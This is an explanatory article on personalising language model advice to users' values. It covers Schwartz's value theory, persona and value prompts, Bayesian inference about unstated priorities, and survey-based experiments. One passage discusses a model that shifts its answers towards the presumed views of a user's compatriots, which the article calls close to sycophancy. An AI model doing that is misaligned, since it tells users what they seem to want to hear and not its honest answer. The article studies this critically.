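# Personalising language model responses: stated personas and values compared with inferred values

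## Stated values, unstated values and the ways a model can use them

Personalising a language model means adapting its responses to the person using it. Some personalisation changes only the style, such as giving shorter answers or using less jargon. It is harder to adapt to a person's values, the lasting principles, such as security or independence, that guide their choices across many situations. Developers mostly train a model to answer everyone the same way. This works for factual questions but much less well for advice, where a good answer depends on who is asking. Conflicts between values are common in requests for advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, found such conflicts in 25% of the personal advice requests they sampled from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

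Suppose a user asks whether to take a better-paid job in a city where the user's partner does not want to live. If the user adds that career comes first for the next few years, a useful answer starts from the job: how to negotiate the start date, whether the couple could keep two homes for a while. If the user adds that the relationship comes first, the same facts call for different advice, perhaps about asking the present employer for a raise. And if the user adds nothing, the model has to guess which consideration weighs more, or find a way of answering that does not depend on the guess. (There may also be a consideration it has no inkling of, such as a debt.)

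Most users don't state their values. *Drift* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025) starts from the observation that people struggle to put their preferences into words. Schwartz (2022), the psychologist whose theory of values this research often uses, offers a reason: people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions, and notice them mainly when two values they cherish conflict. The job offer involves such a conflict, so that user could probably name a priority if asked, whereas someone who wants a restaurant bill worked out probably could not.

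### Values, preferences and two ways of measuring them

A preference is a liking for one option over another in a particular matter, and it may or may not rest on a value. Someone who would rather turn the job down may be protecting the partner's happiness, their own safety in a familiar place, or a family custom of living near the grandparents. The preference is the same in each case, so a model can infer very little from it alone about what that person would want in a different decision, such as whether to lend money to a brother.

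*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance", that serve as guiding principles in a life. It lists 19 values, a finer division of the ten that Schwartz proposed in 1992. Several are relevant to the job decision. Achievement (success by social standards) and power over resources favour going. Benevolence–caring (devotion to the welfare of one's own circle) favours the partner. Self-direction in action (the freedom to decide what one does) could favour either, depending on whether the person feels restricted by the present job or by the prospect of the new one.

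The 19 values form a circle. Adjacent values tend to be compatible, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict: openness to change is opposite conservation (order, tradition, security), and self-enhancement is opposite concern for others. Learning that somebody ranks achievement very high is therefore also weak evidence about where they rank benevolence. To measure a person's values, researchers use 57 short portraits of people, three per value, and ask respondents how much each one resembles them. Respondents don't have to name a value, so even this "explicit" measurement is an inference from their answers. Schwartz and colleagues tested the scheme on 6,059 people in ten countries. The data supported 19 distinct values and mostly supported their predicted order around the circle, though these were convenience samples and nearly two thirds of the participants were students.

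The World Values Survey records people's beliefs and opinions on set topics, rather than a weight for each entry in a fixed list of values. Since 1981 its researchers have put a standard questionnaire to representative national samples in almost 120 societies, with questions on topics including religion, gender roles, democracy, work and immigration. An eighth wave began in January 2024, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page. The survey appeals to AI researchers because people have already answered its questions, so researchers can ask a model the same ones and compare the answers.

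### Answering as a person, for a person, and predicting a person

Research on personalisation often conflates three tasks. Suppose a person who puts family first is deciding whether to take a job away from home. A model answering *as* that person plays a part and says, in the first person, that it would stay. A model answering *for* that person gives them advice, which may include facts or options they had not thought of. A model *predicting* that person estimates what they will actually do, and a devoted partner with a large debt may well take the job. A good prediction can therefore be poor advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh make this distinction explicitly. They want a response to reflect the user's priorities, and do not score it by whether it matches what the user would choose.

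On a factual question the three should agree. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, give the example of a 20-year-old American woman and whether she is old enough to drive, which has the same answer whether the model plays her, advises her or describes her. To see what happens on questions of value, they put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models, in seven languages and for 13 combinations of language and country. One prompt said "I am from" the country, a second told the model to answer as if it came from there, and a third asked how someone from there would answer. For each question they computed

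gain = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

where d is a distance between 0 and 1, H the spread of real answers in that country, B the model's answer in English with no country mentioned, and R its answer under the prompt. A positive gain means that the prompt moved the model towards the real respondents.

For GPT-5.4, the average gain was 0.007 when the user only named a country, 0.031 when the model answered as a national of that country, and 0.073 when it made a prediction. Even the largest gain closed only about a fifth of the starting distance of about 0.34. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B followed the same order, while those for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were nearly equal in all three cases, at 0.018 to 0.019. Gains were largest on religion and much smaller on trust in institutions and on democracy.

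The low score for "I am from" needs careful interpretation, because that prompt did not ask for a tailored answer and every prompt ended by telling the model to pick the option closest to "your view". A model that shifts its answer towards the presumed views of the user's compatriots is arguably behaving worse than one that doesn't, since the shift is close to sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user where an independent answer would differ. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on which behaviour is right, but their result shows that a score under one wording cannot be assumed to hold for the others. This matters because persona experiments usually test how well a model answers as somebody, while an assistant mostly answers a user.

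Matching an individual's answers is also much harder than matching a country's. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested how well four models could predict individual respondents' answers. On the World Values Survey, when the prompt asked for a single answer, the models scored 13.9 to 21.8 percentage points below a simple baseline that used only demographics.

### Steerable pluralism and the four steps

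The aim of answering for a particular person is what Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call *steerable pluralism*. A model is steerably pluralistic if, given a request x and an attribute a (a value, a culture, a school of thought), its response M(x, a) faithfully reflects a, meaning that the response is consistent with a or follows from it. They also describe *Overton-pluralistic* models, which present all the reasonable answers, as in the balanced reply to the job question, and *distributionally pluralistic* models, which give each answer as often as some population would. Distributional pluralism suits simulated surveys but is poorly suited to giving advice.

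Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge two difficulties with the definition. Somebody has to decide which attributes a model may reflect, since few people want a model that can be steered towards hatred. Broad attributes also invite stereotyping, because the people covered by "a Catholic" or "a Kenyan" disagree about many things. Unstated values raise a third difficulty, because the definition takes the attribute a as given. A model that answers perfectly for a career-first user satisfies the definition even if the actual user doesn't put their career first.

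So value personalisation needs more than steering. It has four steps:

1. Gather evidence about the user: choices, survey answers, past conversations, or a plain statement.
2. Estimate the user's values from that evidence.
3. Decide which of those values matter to this request.
4. Write a response that gives them weight.

When a user states a priority, the model can skip most of the first two steps. It must still judge whether the value is relevant, because on Schwartz's account values guide action only when they are both important to the person and relevant to the situation. A love of tradition, for example, should not affect an answer about spreadsheet formulas. The fourth step can fail even when the other three succeed. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) found that current instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests,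 reduces its ability to steer to one person's subjective judgments. Sorensen's results for the second step are more encouraging, as written descriptions of values inferred from a person's past judgments kept over 70% of the predictive information in those judgments.

### The arithmetic of guessing

Write x for the request, y for the response and u for the user's values. If the user has stated u, the model draws its response from p(y | x, u), the probability of each response given the request and those values. If the model has only some evidence D, it must average over the values the user might hold:

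p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, u) · p(u | D), summed over every possible u

The new term, p(u | D), is the model's estimate of the user's values, u, given the evidence, D. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to p(D | u) · p(u), where p(D | u) is how likely the evidence would be from someone with those values and p(u) is how common such people are in general.

In the job question, the user may put either career or partner first, and the two start out equally likely. The user mentions still regretting a promotion turned down years ago. If a career-first person is twice as likely as a partner-first person to say this, the odds of career first move from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 2/3. The user then asks how quickly people rise at the new firm. If this remark is independent of the first and equally strong evidence, the odds become 4:1 and the probability 4/5.

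Whether that is enough to act on depends on the stakes. Suppose a correctly tailored answer scores 1, a wrongly tailored one −1, and a balanced answer 0.4 whoever the user is. If p is the probability of the likelier priority, tailoring to it has an expected score of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which exceeds 0.4 only when p is above 0.7. The model should therefore stay balanced after one remark, when p is 2/3, but tailor its answer after two, when p is 4/5 and the expected score is 0.6. If a wrongly tailored answer scores −3 instead of −1, the threshold rises to 0.85, and two remarks are no longer enough.

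Choosing the best response also differs from sampling responses in proportion to how likely each priority is. A model that gave the career-first answer two thirds of the time and the partner-first answer one third of the time would score 1/9 on average, which is worse than always tailoring the answer to the likelier priority (1/3) or always giving a balanced one.

The assistant can also ask the user. If the user replies honestly and the annoyance of being asked subtracts c, asking yields 1 − c, which is better than a tailored answer with a 4/5 chance of being right whenever c is below 0.4. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) offers more options for the same problem. Evidence for a preference may be established, uncertain or revised by newer evidence, and the assistant may act on it, ask, confirm, hedge or recalibrate.

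Suppose the user says instead that the new salary is a third higher. People with either priority would mention that equally often, so the odds are multiplied by 1 and don't change, even after ten such remarks. A long chat history can therefore leave a model's estimate of a user's priorities where it started. Rephrasing an informative remark also adds no further information, since the repetitions are not independent.

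In the example, the model is given the factor of 2. In practice it has to estimate how much more likely a remark is under one priority than another, and it can be wrong. If the true factor is 1.2, two remarks justify a probability of 0.59. A model that estimates 0.8 will tailor its answer and get 0.18 on average, when the balanced answer would have got 0.4.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, tested whether Gemma-2 9B, a small model from 2024, updates in this way. The model recommended one of three flights in each of five rounds. After each round it saw which flight the user preferred, and it had to infer the hidden weights the user gave to price, duration, stops and departure time. Without modification, it agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant about one time in three, which is roughly chance.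 Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, raised agreement to 69% when the examples showed the user's true choices and to 84% when they showed the ideal assistant's recommendations, including its early mistakes. So a small model can learn the skill but does not have it by default, which leaves largely open how well today's largest models do. The task is also relatively easy, because the preferences concern only flights, their weights never change, and in the basic version the simulated user always picks the best option.

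### Values in requests that mention none

Unlike the job question, most requests give no sign that anything is at stake. Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, gave 30 ordinary tasks to 100 American crowdworkers and ran each task 100 times on each of six models. The instructions named no values, but every task could be done in ways that favour a particular value. On 21 of the 30 tasks, all six models differed significantly from the crowdworkers.

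One task was to buy a fruit basket, for $50 at a farmers' market or $45 at a chain store. Seventy-six percent of the crowdworkers chose the market. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always chose it, and none of the other five models chose it more than 5% of the time. Another task was to buy a battery, for $12.50 from a shop that sells its customers' data or $15 from one that does not. Every model always chose the $15 shop, as did 70% of the crowdworkers. When asked for a restaurant bill with tip, GPT-3.5 added 9% on average and the crowdworkers added 19%.

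The purchases were pretend, and the participants, all in one country, could probably tell that some tasks had an ethical side. The main runs, in 2024, included models that were already old. The models' choices also shifted with the order of the options, although no order that Arunasalam and colleagues tried brought them into line with the people's choices. The more durable finding is that the models differed from one another on 27 of the 30 tasks. A model with no evidence about its user still has to buy from one shop or the other, so the value it favours depends on which model the user is using.

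Arunasalam and colleagues argue that if 60% of people would pick the greener product, an assistant should find out whether its user is one of them, rather than pick that product 60% of the time. Of the models they tested, only GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro asked clarifying questions, and only occasionally, about the size of the tip or the user's interest in particular stocks.

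## Persona prompts: telling the model to answer as a kind of person

A persona prompt describes a kind of person, usually by age, sex, occupation or politics, and tells the model to answer as that person would. It is about the easiest way to personalise a model, because it needs no further training and can be a single sentence. Social scientists adopted it early to imitate survey respondents, and most of the evidence about it still comes from surveys. This evidence clearly shows that one model gives very different answers under different personas, but it is harder to show that those answers suit the particular people the personas describe.

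### Simulated voters

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, gave GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, thousands of short first-person backstories. Each backstory came from one real participant in an American survey and listed facts such as race, sex, age, party and ideology. The model then completed a sentence about how this person had voted. Argyle and colleagues call the method *silicon sampling*, and it relies on a simple identity:

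P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over every backstory B

Here V is a vote and B is a voter's background. Internet text over-represents some kinds of people, so a model trained on it has the wrong P(B), the mix of backgrounds. Argyle and colleagues took that mix from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, and used the model only for P(V | B), the probability of a vote given a background.

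GPT-3's simulated vote shares were close to the survey results. In 2012, 40.4% of survey respondents who backed a main candidate chose Mitt Romney, compared with 39.1% in the simulation. Donald Trump's share was 47.7% in the survey and 43.2% in the simulation in 2016, then 41.2% and 47.2% in 2020, a year the model's training data did not reach. Individually, the simulated voters made the same choice as their real counterparts in 85% to 89% of cases. Most of that agreement probably comes from the party label in the backstory, since agreement was 97% for strong partisans but only 53% to 62% for people who leaned to neither party, where random guessing would give 50%.

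Argyle and colleagues say that their method does not imply the simulation of a specific individual. For a wider range of survey questions, they compared only how strongly pairs of answers were associated among real and simulated respondents. The mean difference was −0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, although positive and negative errors partly cancel in that figure. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that samples from GPT-5.4, a newer model, still diverge meaningfully from human ones under both methods it compares.

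### Views that a persona fails to bring out

Voting is an unusually easy case, since party says so much about it. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls, on subjects from guns to personal relationships, and compared nine models with 60 groups of Americans. For each question they read off the probability that a model gave to each answer, then scored its match with a group's real spread of answers:

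alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1), averaged over the questions

N is the number of options. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If a whole group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale and the model puts all its probability on the next option, W is 1 and the alignment is 2/3. If the model puts it all on the opposite end, the alignment is 0.

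Santurkar and colleagues found that, without a persona, every one of the 60 groups resembled the general public more closely than any of the models did. They then tried to bring the models closer to 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They stated the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biography, and as an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question they counted whichever wording worked best, which favours the models. Most models moved closer to the groups, but by a similar amount for nearly all of them, so a group that a model matched badly before the prompt was still one of its worst matches afterwards.

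One of the newer models, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. It had converged on the most common view among liberals and moderates, and gave Joe Biden an approval rate of 99%. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a model that correctly described a 70/30 split of opinion but gave the majority answer in all 200 calls when the prompt asked for one answer at a time. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, models matched the spread of American opinion much better when they wrote out a probability for each option than when they answered as one respondent after another. So the models can describe more of a group's variety than they show in role-play.

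People whose views do not fit their group are another difficulty. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) calls a persona *incongruous* if one of its traits makes another less likely among real survey respondents. Its example is a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Such people are common in the Pew survey data, where 44.5% of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

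Each persona in the experiment combined a group (liberal or conservative, Black or white, male or female) with a stance on one issue. Seven models wrote statements in character, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the stance or its opposite. On a sample of 1,200 statements, its judgments closely matched those of human raters. The steerability score is the share of statements that supported the persona's stance. On average, it was 9.7 percentage points lower for incongruous personas than for congruous ones. The gap was widest for political personas, with scores of 92.5% for congruous personas and 75.9% for incongruous ones, so about a quarter of the statements for incongruous political personas opposed a view stated outright in the prompt.

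Training on human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers shape the model, had a mixed effect. Among the models built on Llama, those with such training scored 90.3%, against 81.1% for models that had only learned from example answers. They also said less varied things. Liu and colleagues measured how far apart a model's statements for one persona lay in meaning, and found falls in diversity of up to 58.2%. GPT-3.5 was the easiest model to steer and by far the least diverse. (These models differed in more than their use of feedback, so the comparison is not a clean one.)

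Liu and colleagues also found that a model's multiple-choice answers hardly predict what it will write. Models were easier to steer towards the stance they had picked in multiple-choice questions only 51.5% of the time. Nearly all the other evidence on personas comes from multiple-choice questions, whereas an assistant mostly writes prose.

### How far a prompt moves a model, and in which direction

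A persona prompt has to move the model away from the way it answers by default. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, a benchmark from IBM Research, define *prompt steerability* as the extent to which prompting alone can shift a model's behaviour from that baseline. They put a few statements of a trait into the system prompt as principles, for instance that it is important to do a thorough job. Then they ask the model whether it would say other statements about the same trait. Steerability in the positive direction is

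γ⁺ = [W(p, p⁺) − W(pₖ, p⁺)] / W(p⁺, p⁻)

where p is the model's baseline behaviour, pₖ its behaviour after k statements, p⁺ and p⁻ the two extremes of the trait, and W the same distance as before.

Suppose behaviour is measured as a single number, the chance of a conscientious answer. A model starts at 0.8, one prompt raises it to 0.95, and an opposite prompt lowers it to 0.3. The positive index is then 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 and the negative index is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The positive index could not have exceeded 0.2, because the model started only 0.2 below the maximum of 1. A low score can therefore mean that the prompt had little influence on the model or that the model was already close to the limit.

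The six models in the benchmark started from skewed baselines and moved further in one direction than in the other. After one statement, Llama 3 8B scored an average of 0.22 in the positive direction and 0.56 in the negative, while Granite 7B scored only 0.05 and 0.16. More statements usually moved a model further. All six are small models from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are out of date. Miehling and colleagues draw a more durable argument from them, which is that training pulls a model towards one way of behaving, and that the harder it is to steer the model away from that, the fewer kinds of people a prompt can make it represent.

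Steerability in this sense measures movement towards a trait, not towards the people who have it. Wedgwood and colleagues measured both in their World Values Survey experiment, which collected 21,008 responses across 13 combinations of country and language. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the shift, the distance between the model's new answer and its answer in English with no country mentioned. The second is the gain, again meaning how much closer the prompt brought the model to real answers from that country.

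| Model | User's country named | Persona from the country | Forecast for the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.166 / 0.007 | 0.193 / 0.031 | 0.261 / 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.150 / 0.018 | 0.192 / 0.019 | 0.209 / 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.168 / 0.038 | 0.216 / 0.059 | 0.238 / 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.169 / −0.007 | 0.216 / 0.020 | 0.255 / 0.034 |

Every prompt changed the answers far more than it improved them. Personas changed all four models' answers by about 0.2, but the improvement was only between a tenth and just over a quarter of that. The size of the change therefore overstates how well the personas worked.

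Part of the remaining distance is unavoidable. Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer with a whole country's spread of answers, and no single answer can match a divided country. If people split evenly over four ordered options, even the best single answer is a third of the scale away from them. The gains are still comparable with one another, and forecasts did better than personas in all 13 combinations for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in 11 for Qwen and in 7 for Claude. (Gemini's narrow lead comes with a caveat, as it gave a usable answer to only 79% of the forecasting questions.)

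Forecasts improved most for countries whose answers differ greatly from the models' defaults. Jordan had the largest forecasting gain for three of the four models, and Egypt, India and China also had large gains. Gains were small for Great Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's forecasts for all three moved away from the real answers. GPT-5.4 largely recovered the order of countries by religiosity, but it greatly overestimated Indians' trust in institutions and missed the high trust that Chinese respondents report. These results would be expected of a model that has learned the well-known contrasts between countries and little else. Training for a region did not help much. Jais, a small model built for Arabic, had a negative forecasting gain on the three Arabic-speaking countries, while all four larger models had positive gains.

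### Variation between groups and within them

These country scores all describe averages or spreads for whole populations, but a user is one person. A small example shows how much difference that makes. Four people in each of two towns rate how much a partner's wishes should count when a better job comes up elsewhere, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (above everything). The answers in the northern town are 2, 4, 6 and 8, which average 5, and those in the southern town are 4, 6, 8 and 10, which average 7. The overall average is 6.

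Each town's average is 1 point from the overall average, so the variance between towns is 1. Within each town the answers lie 3, 1, 1 and 3 points from the town's average, so the variance within towns is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5. The total variance is 6, and differences between the towns account for 1/6 of it, or about 17%. Statisticians call this share η² (eta-squared). Although the towns' averages differ, three of the four northern answers also occur in the south.

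The table gives the average squared error of four ways a model could guess each person's answer from the town alone.

| Guess | Town averages right? | Spread right? | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 for everybody | No | No | 6 |
| 5 in the north, 7 in the south | Yes | No | 5 |
| 3 in the north, 9 in the south | No | No | 9 |
| The town's real answers, dealt out at random | Yes | Yes | 10 |

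By this measure, guessing the town's average is the best anyone can do knowing only the town, and it is only slightly better than ignoring the town. Exaggerating the difference between the towns is much worse than ignoring it. The last method reproduces both towns' answers exactly, so it would pass any test that compares whole populations. But it is the worst of the four at predicting individuals, because it assigns those answers to the wrong people.

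Real groups often explain even less than these towns do. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, examined ten sets of judgments, such as whether a message is toxic, polite or ironic. Facts about the person judging, mostly demographic, explained less than 10% of the variance in nine of the sets and 10.6% in the other. Facts that included party and political attitudes explained 72% of the variance in the 2012 American presidential vote. Argyle and colleagues had therefore tested personas on a question where facts about a person predict the answer unusually well.

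Hu and Collier then gave several models personas based on 600 respondents and asked them 21 survey questions, some easy to predict from background and some hard. The better a linear regression could predict the answers, the better the models did. One of the best, a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2, captured 81% of the variance that the regression explained. Where the regression explained less than a tenth of the variance, the models often explained none. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that a persona helps when its attributes correlate with the answer. Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, found no clear overall benefit. They tested two open-weight models on more than 70,000 answers by American respondents to the World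 Values Survey, and personas often made the match worse, mostly on a few questions and for under-represented groups.

Models mostly exaggerate the weak link between background and opinion, as in the third row of the table, and this makes the link more harmful. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The larger models in that benchmark stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one.

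In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) ran the most direct test of whether a model given a persona answers as the individual it describes would. They built 14,000 personas, each from one participant in the European Social Survey, and compared the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini to 15 questions with the participant's own. Each persona contained 31 facts, including 21 ratings of personal values. These facts explained 19% of the variance in the participants' answers, but 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's.

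The detail did not improve accuracy much. The two models' answers correlated with people's actual answers at 0.28 and 0.26, whereas predictions from a regression on the same facts correlated at about 0.44, so the facts contained usable information that the models handled badly. Running the same persona again did not reproduce the remaining differences between individuals either, as the variance between GPT-5-mini's runs was only 12% of the human variance that the facts left unexplained. Some of that human variance is noise, since people do not always answer the same question the same way, but the gap persisted when Suchecki and Florès allowed for very unreliable human answers.

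Both of those models are small. The newest evidence on a large one comes from *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026), which tested GPT-6.1-Sol in October 2026 alongside two smaller open models. With ordinary demographic personas, political party explained 7.6 times as much of the variance in GPT-6.1-Sol's answers as in those of real Americans, and the spread of opinion within each party was 41% of the human level. The open models showed the same distortions to a lesser degree. GPT-6.1-Sol took only one of the three surveys, and it answered all the questions for each persona at once, which may have made its answers more uniform. Even so, these results don't suggest that greater capability fixes the problem.

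### From many views to many users

Persona experiments support the claim that for every view there is a prompt that will make the model express it, with exceptions such as the incongruous personas. They do not show that a system can find the right prompt for its user, because in every one of these experiments the researchers already knew whom the persona should describe. A model that can answer as a liberal, a conservative, a Jordanian or a widow therefore cannot be assumed to serve all of these people.

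Bang and colleagues found that common ways of adding variety, such as making the model's sampling more random, weakened the link between party and opinion mainly by making each persona inconsistent. On one of the open models, such personas were 33% to 59% as consistent as people who took the same survey twice. Bang and colleagues proposed instead giving each persona a fixed level of interest in politics, a set of value priorities and a few departures from its party's line. They also adjusted the totals, overall and within each party, to match those of a separate group of respondents to the same survey. On the same model and survey, consistency rose to 95% of the human level, and opinions on unrelated issues were about as weakly correlated as they are among real people.

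This is progress for anyone who wants to try out a questionnaire. But the value priorities were drawn at random, regardless of what the respondents had said. The method makes a population look realistic by inventing the individuals in it, which roughly matches the last row of the table. If an assistant invented its user's values this way, its answers would vary more, but it would give worse advice.

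Group membership is still weak evidence about a user, and a model could in principle weight it accordingly. In the earlier example of a user choosing between a better-paid job and a partner's wishes, a correctly tailored answer scored 1, a wrongly tailored one −1 and a balanced one 0.4. The model might know only the user's age group, in which 60% of people put the partner first. A persona prompt that brings out the group's most common view would then produce partner-first advice every time, with an average score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, half that of the balanced answer. If the share were 90%, tailoring would score 0.8, twice as much as the balanced answer. The figures on presidential votes show that some groups do agree this strongly on some questions, but people want advice on few of those questions.

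Even a perfect portrayal might not make good advice. Santurkar and colleagues warn that steering a model towards a group's opinions could create echo chambers. Someone who mentions being a Democrat has not asked to hear only what Democrats usually think. Miehling and colleagues note that targeted answers in general require the system to infer what a specific user prefers, and that a wrong estimate degrades the response and may treat some groups unfairly. Only users can judge whether they like responses written with their demographics in view, and the PRISM-X experiment asked them.

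A user can always supply better evidence of their views than a group label. Once a liberal has said that military spending should rise, the word "liberal" should count for almost nothing on that question. Liu and colleagues tested models with this information in the prompt, and the models' failures show that a label can still outweigh what the person has said.

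## Value prompts: giving the model a measured value profile

A value prompt names the values that a response should give weight to, instead of describing a kind of person. If those values come from a questionnaire the user filled in, the model doesn't have to guess them from the user's age or political party. It only has to judge which values are relevant and write the response. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested these steps by giving models real people's questionnaire results and measuring how well the models' advice reflected them.

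### From a questionnaire to a prompt

The profiles came from a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans, who rated from 1 to 6 how much they resembled the people in Schwartz's 57 portraits. Poole and Jahanbakhsh averaged the three ratings for each value, then subtracted each respondent's overall average because some people rate everything highly. Someone who gives achievement a 4 but averages 2.8 therefore favours it much more than someone who gives it a 5 but averages 4.6.

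Many of the 959 profiles were alike, so Poole and Jahanbakhsh kept 152 that differed as much as possible, eight for each value that could rank highest. The selected profiles included people with a few strong priorities and people with hardly any. The test therefore covers varied profiles, but its averages do not describe typical Americans.

They also needed requests in which values conflict, so they had language models write 1,501 first-person dilemmas, each built around two values from different parts of Schwartz's circle and ending in an open question. Such conflicts also occur in real use. They appeared in 23 of 92 personal advice requests (25%), but with so few requests the true share could plausibly be between 17% and 35%. Those 92 requests made up under 1% of the 10,000 opening messages in the sample.

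For each request, a model first rates the relevance of every value as 0, 0.5 or 1. The selection rule is then

s_v = u_v × r_v

where u_v is the user's centred score for value v and r_v is the value's relevance. The two relevant values with the highest s go into the prompt as priorities. Up to two relevant values that the user rates below their own average go in as lower priorities. If no value is relevant, as with a spreadsheet formula, the model gets no value prompt at all.

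Take again the user who is choosing between a better-paid job and a partner's wishes, with invented scores:

| Value | Priority u | Relevance r | s | Place in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism–nature (protecting the environment) | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Self-direction–action (deciding for oneself) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Priority |
| Benevolence–caring | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | Priority |
| Achievement | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | None |
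| Power–resources (wealth) | −0.8 | 1 | −0.8 | Lower priority |

The prompt tells the model to put caring and the freedom to decide above money. It omits nature, although that is this person's highest value. Achievement falls 0.1 short of inclusion, although it is central to the decision and matters to the user more than most values. If the model had judged self-direction irrelevant, achievement would have replaced it and the advice might have favoured the job more. An error in r can therefore be as harmful as an error in u, and a better questionnaire would not prevent errors in r. Poole and Jahanbakhsh point out the related weakness that r is the same for every user, while people may disagree about which values a situation involves.

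### How closely the advice matched the profile

A model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how strongly each response expressed each value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh then compared the order of the relevant values in the response with their order in the user's profile. Their main measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are the same, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Without ties it is

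ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of values and d the difference between a value's two ranks. The user in the table ranks the four relevant values in the order self-direction, caring, achievement, wealth. A response that expresses caring most and self-direction second, with the other two in the right order, has Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.8. A career-first response, with the order achievement, wealth, self-direction, caring, has Σd² = 16 and ρ = −0.6.

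The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and compared several ways of telling it about the user. The demographic prompt gave age, gender, party and ethnicity. The full-profile prompt sorted all 19 values into five bands, from strong priority to much lower priority. The selected-values prompt followed the rule above. Two further methods changed the model as well as the prompt. The first, activation steering, adds a fixed vector for each selected value to the model's internal activations while it writes. The second uses adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. Poole and Jahanbakhsh fine-tuned one adapter for each value on pairs of responses, one that expressed the value and one that did not.

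The table shows the rank correlations for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and a second model judge's rating, from 1 to 5, of the logic of Llama's advice.

| What the model had | Match, Llama | Logic, Llama | Match, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 3.995 | 0.064 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 3.953 | 0.067 |
| Full profile | 0.292 | 3.637 | 0.214 |
| Selected values | 0.372 | 3.811 | 0.354 |
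| Selected values and activation steering | 0.478 | 3.163 | Not tested |
| Selected values and adapters | 0.522 | 3.41 | Not tested |

Demographics added almost nothing, as expected, since group membership is a poor guide to individuals. Measured values helped a lot, and the four prompts ranked in the same order on Gemini. On a third model, Qwen3-8B, selected values alone reached 0.541 and adapters raised this only to 0.593, so the benefit of fine-tuning depends on how well the model already follows a value prompt.

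Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute the advantage over the full profile to the choice of relevant values, but one of their own tests complicates this explanation. When they removed the sentence about lower-priority values, the match on Llama fell from 0.363 to 0.295 (this run used half as many responses), about the same as with the full profile. Naming only two relevant priorities was therefore no better than listing everything. The full profile also shows which values the user ranks low, but it mixes them with many that are irrelevant to the request. The gain seems to require both selecting relevant values and contrasting high priorities with low ones, probably because a model told only what to favour can still favour the other side too.

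*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a larger drop in accuracy from irrelevant information. The study tested six reward models, which score responses and so influence the training of other models. Each had to pick which of two responses suited a user, given a profile of about 200 statements of value, drawn from World Values Survey answers, and four statements about style. The best models chose correctly more than 99% of the time when given only the relevant statements, but less than 75% of the time on the same conversations when given the whole profile, which added true but irrelevant statements. The 99% figure is partly built in, since the study kept only the conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly from the relevant statements alone.

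They also compared values with style by pairing a response that expressed the user's values in a style the user disliked with one that did the reverse. When not told which to prioritise, all six models favoured the response in the preferred style, by an average of about 33 percentage points. This preference remained significant when the profile contained four statements each about values and style. An assistant that learned from such scores could match each user's preferred tone while giving advice that doesn't fit their values.

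### How much of this people noticed

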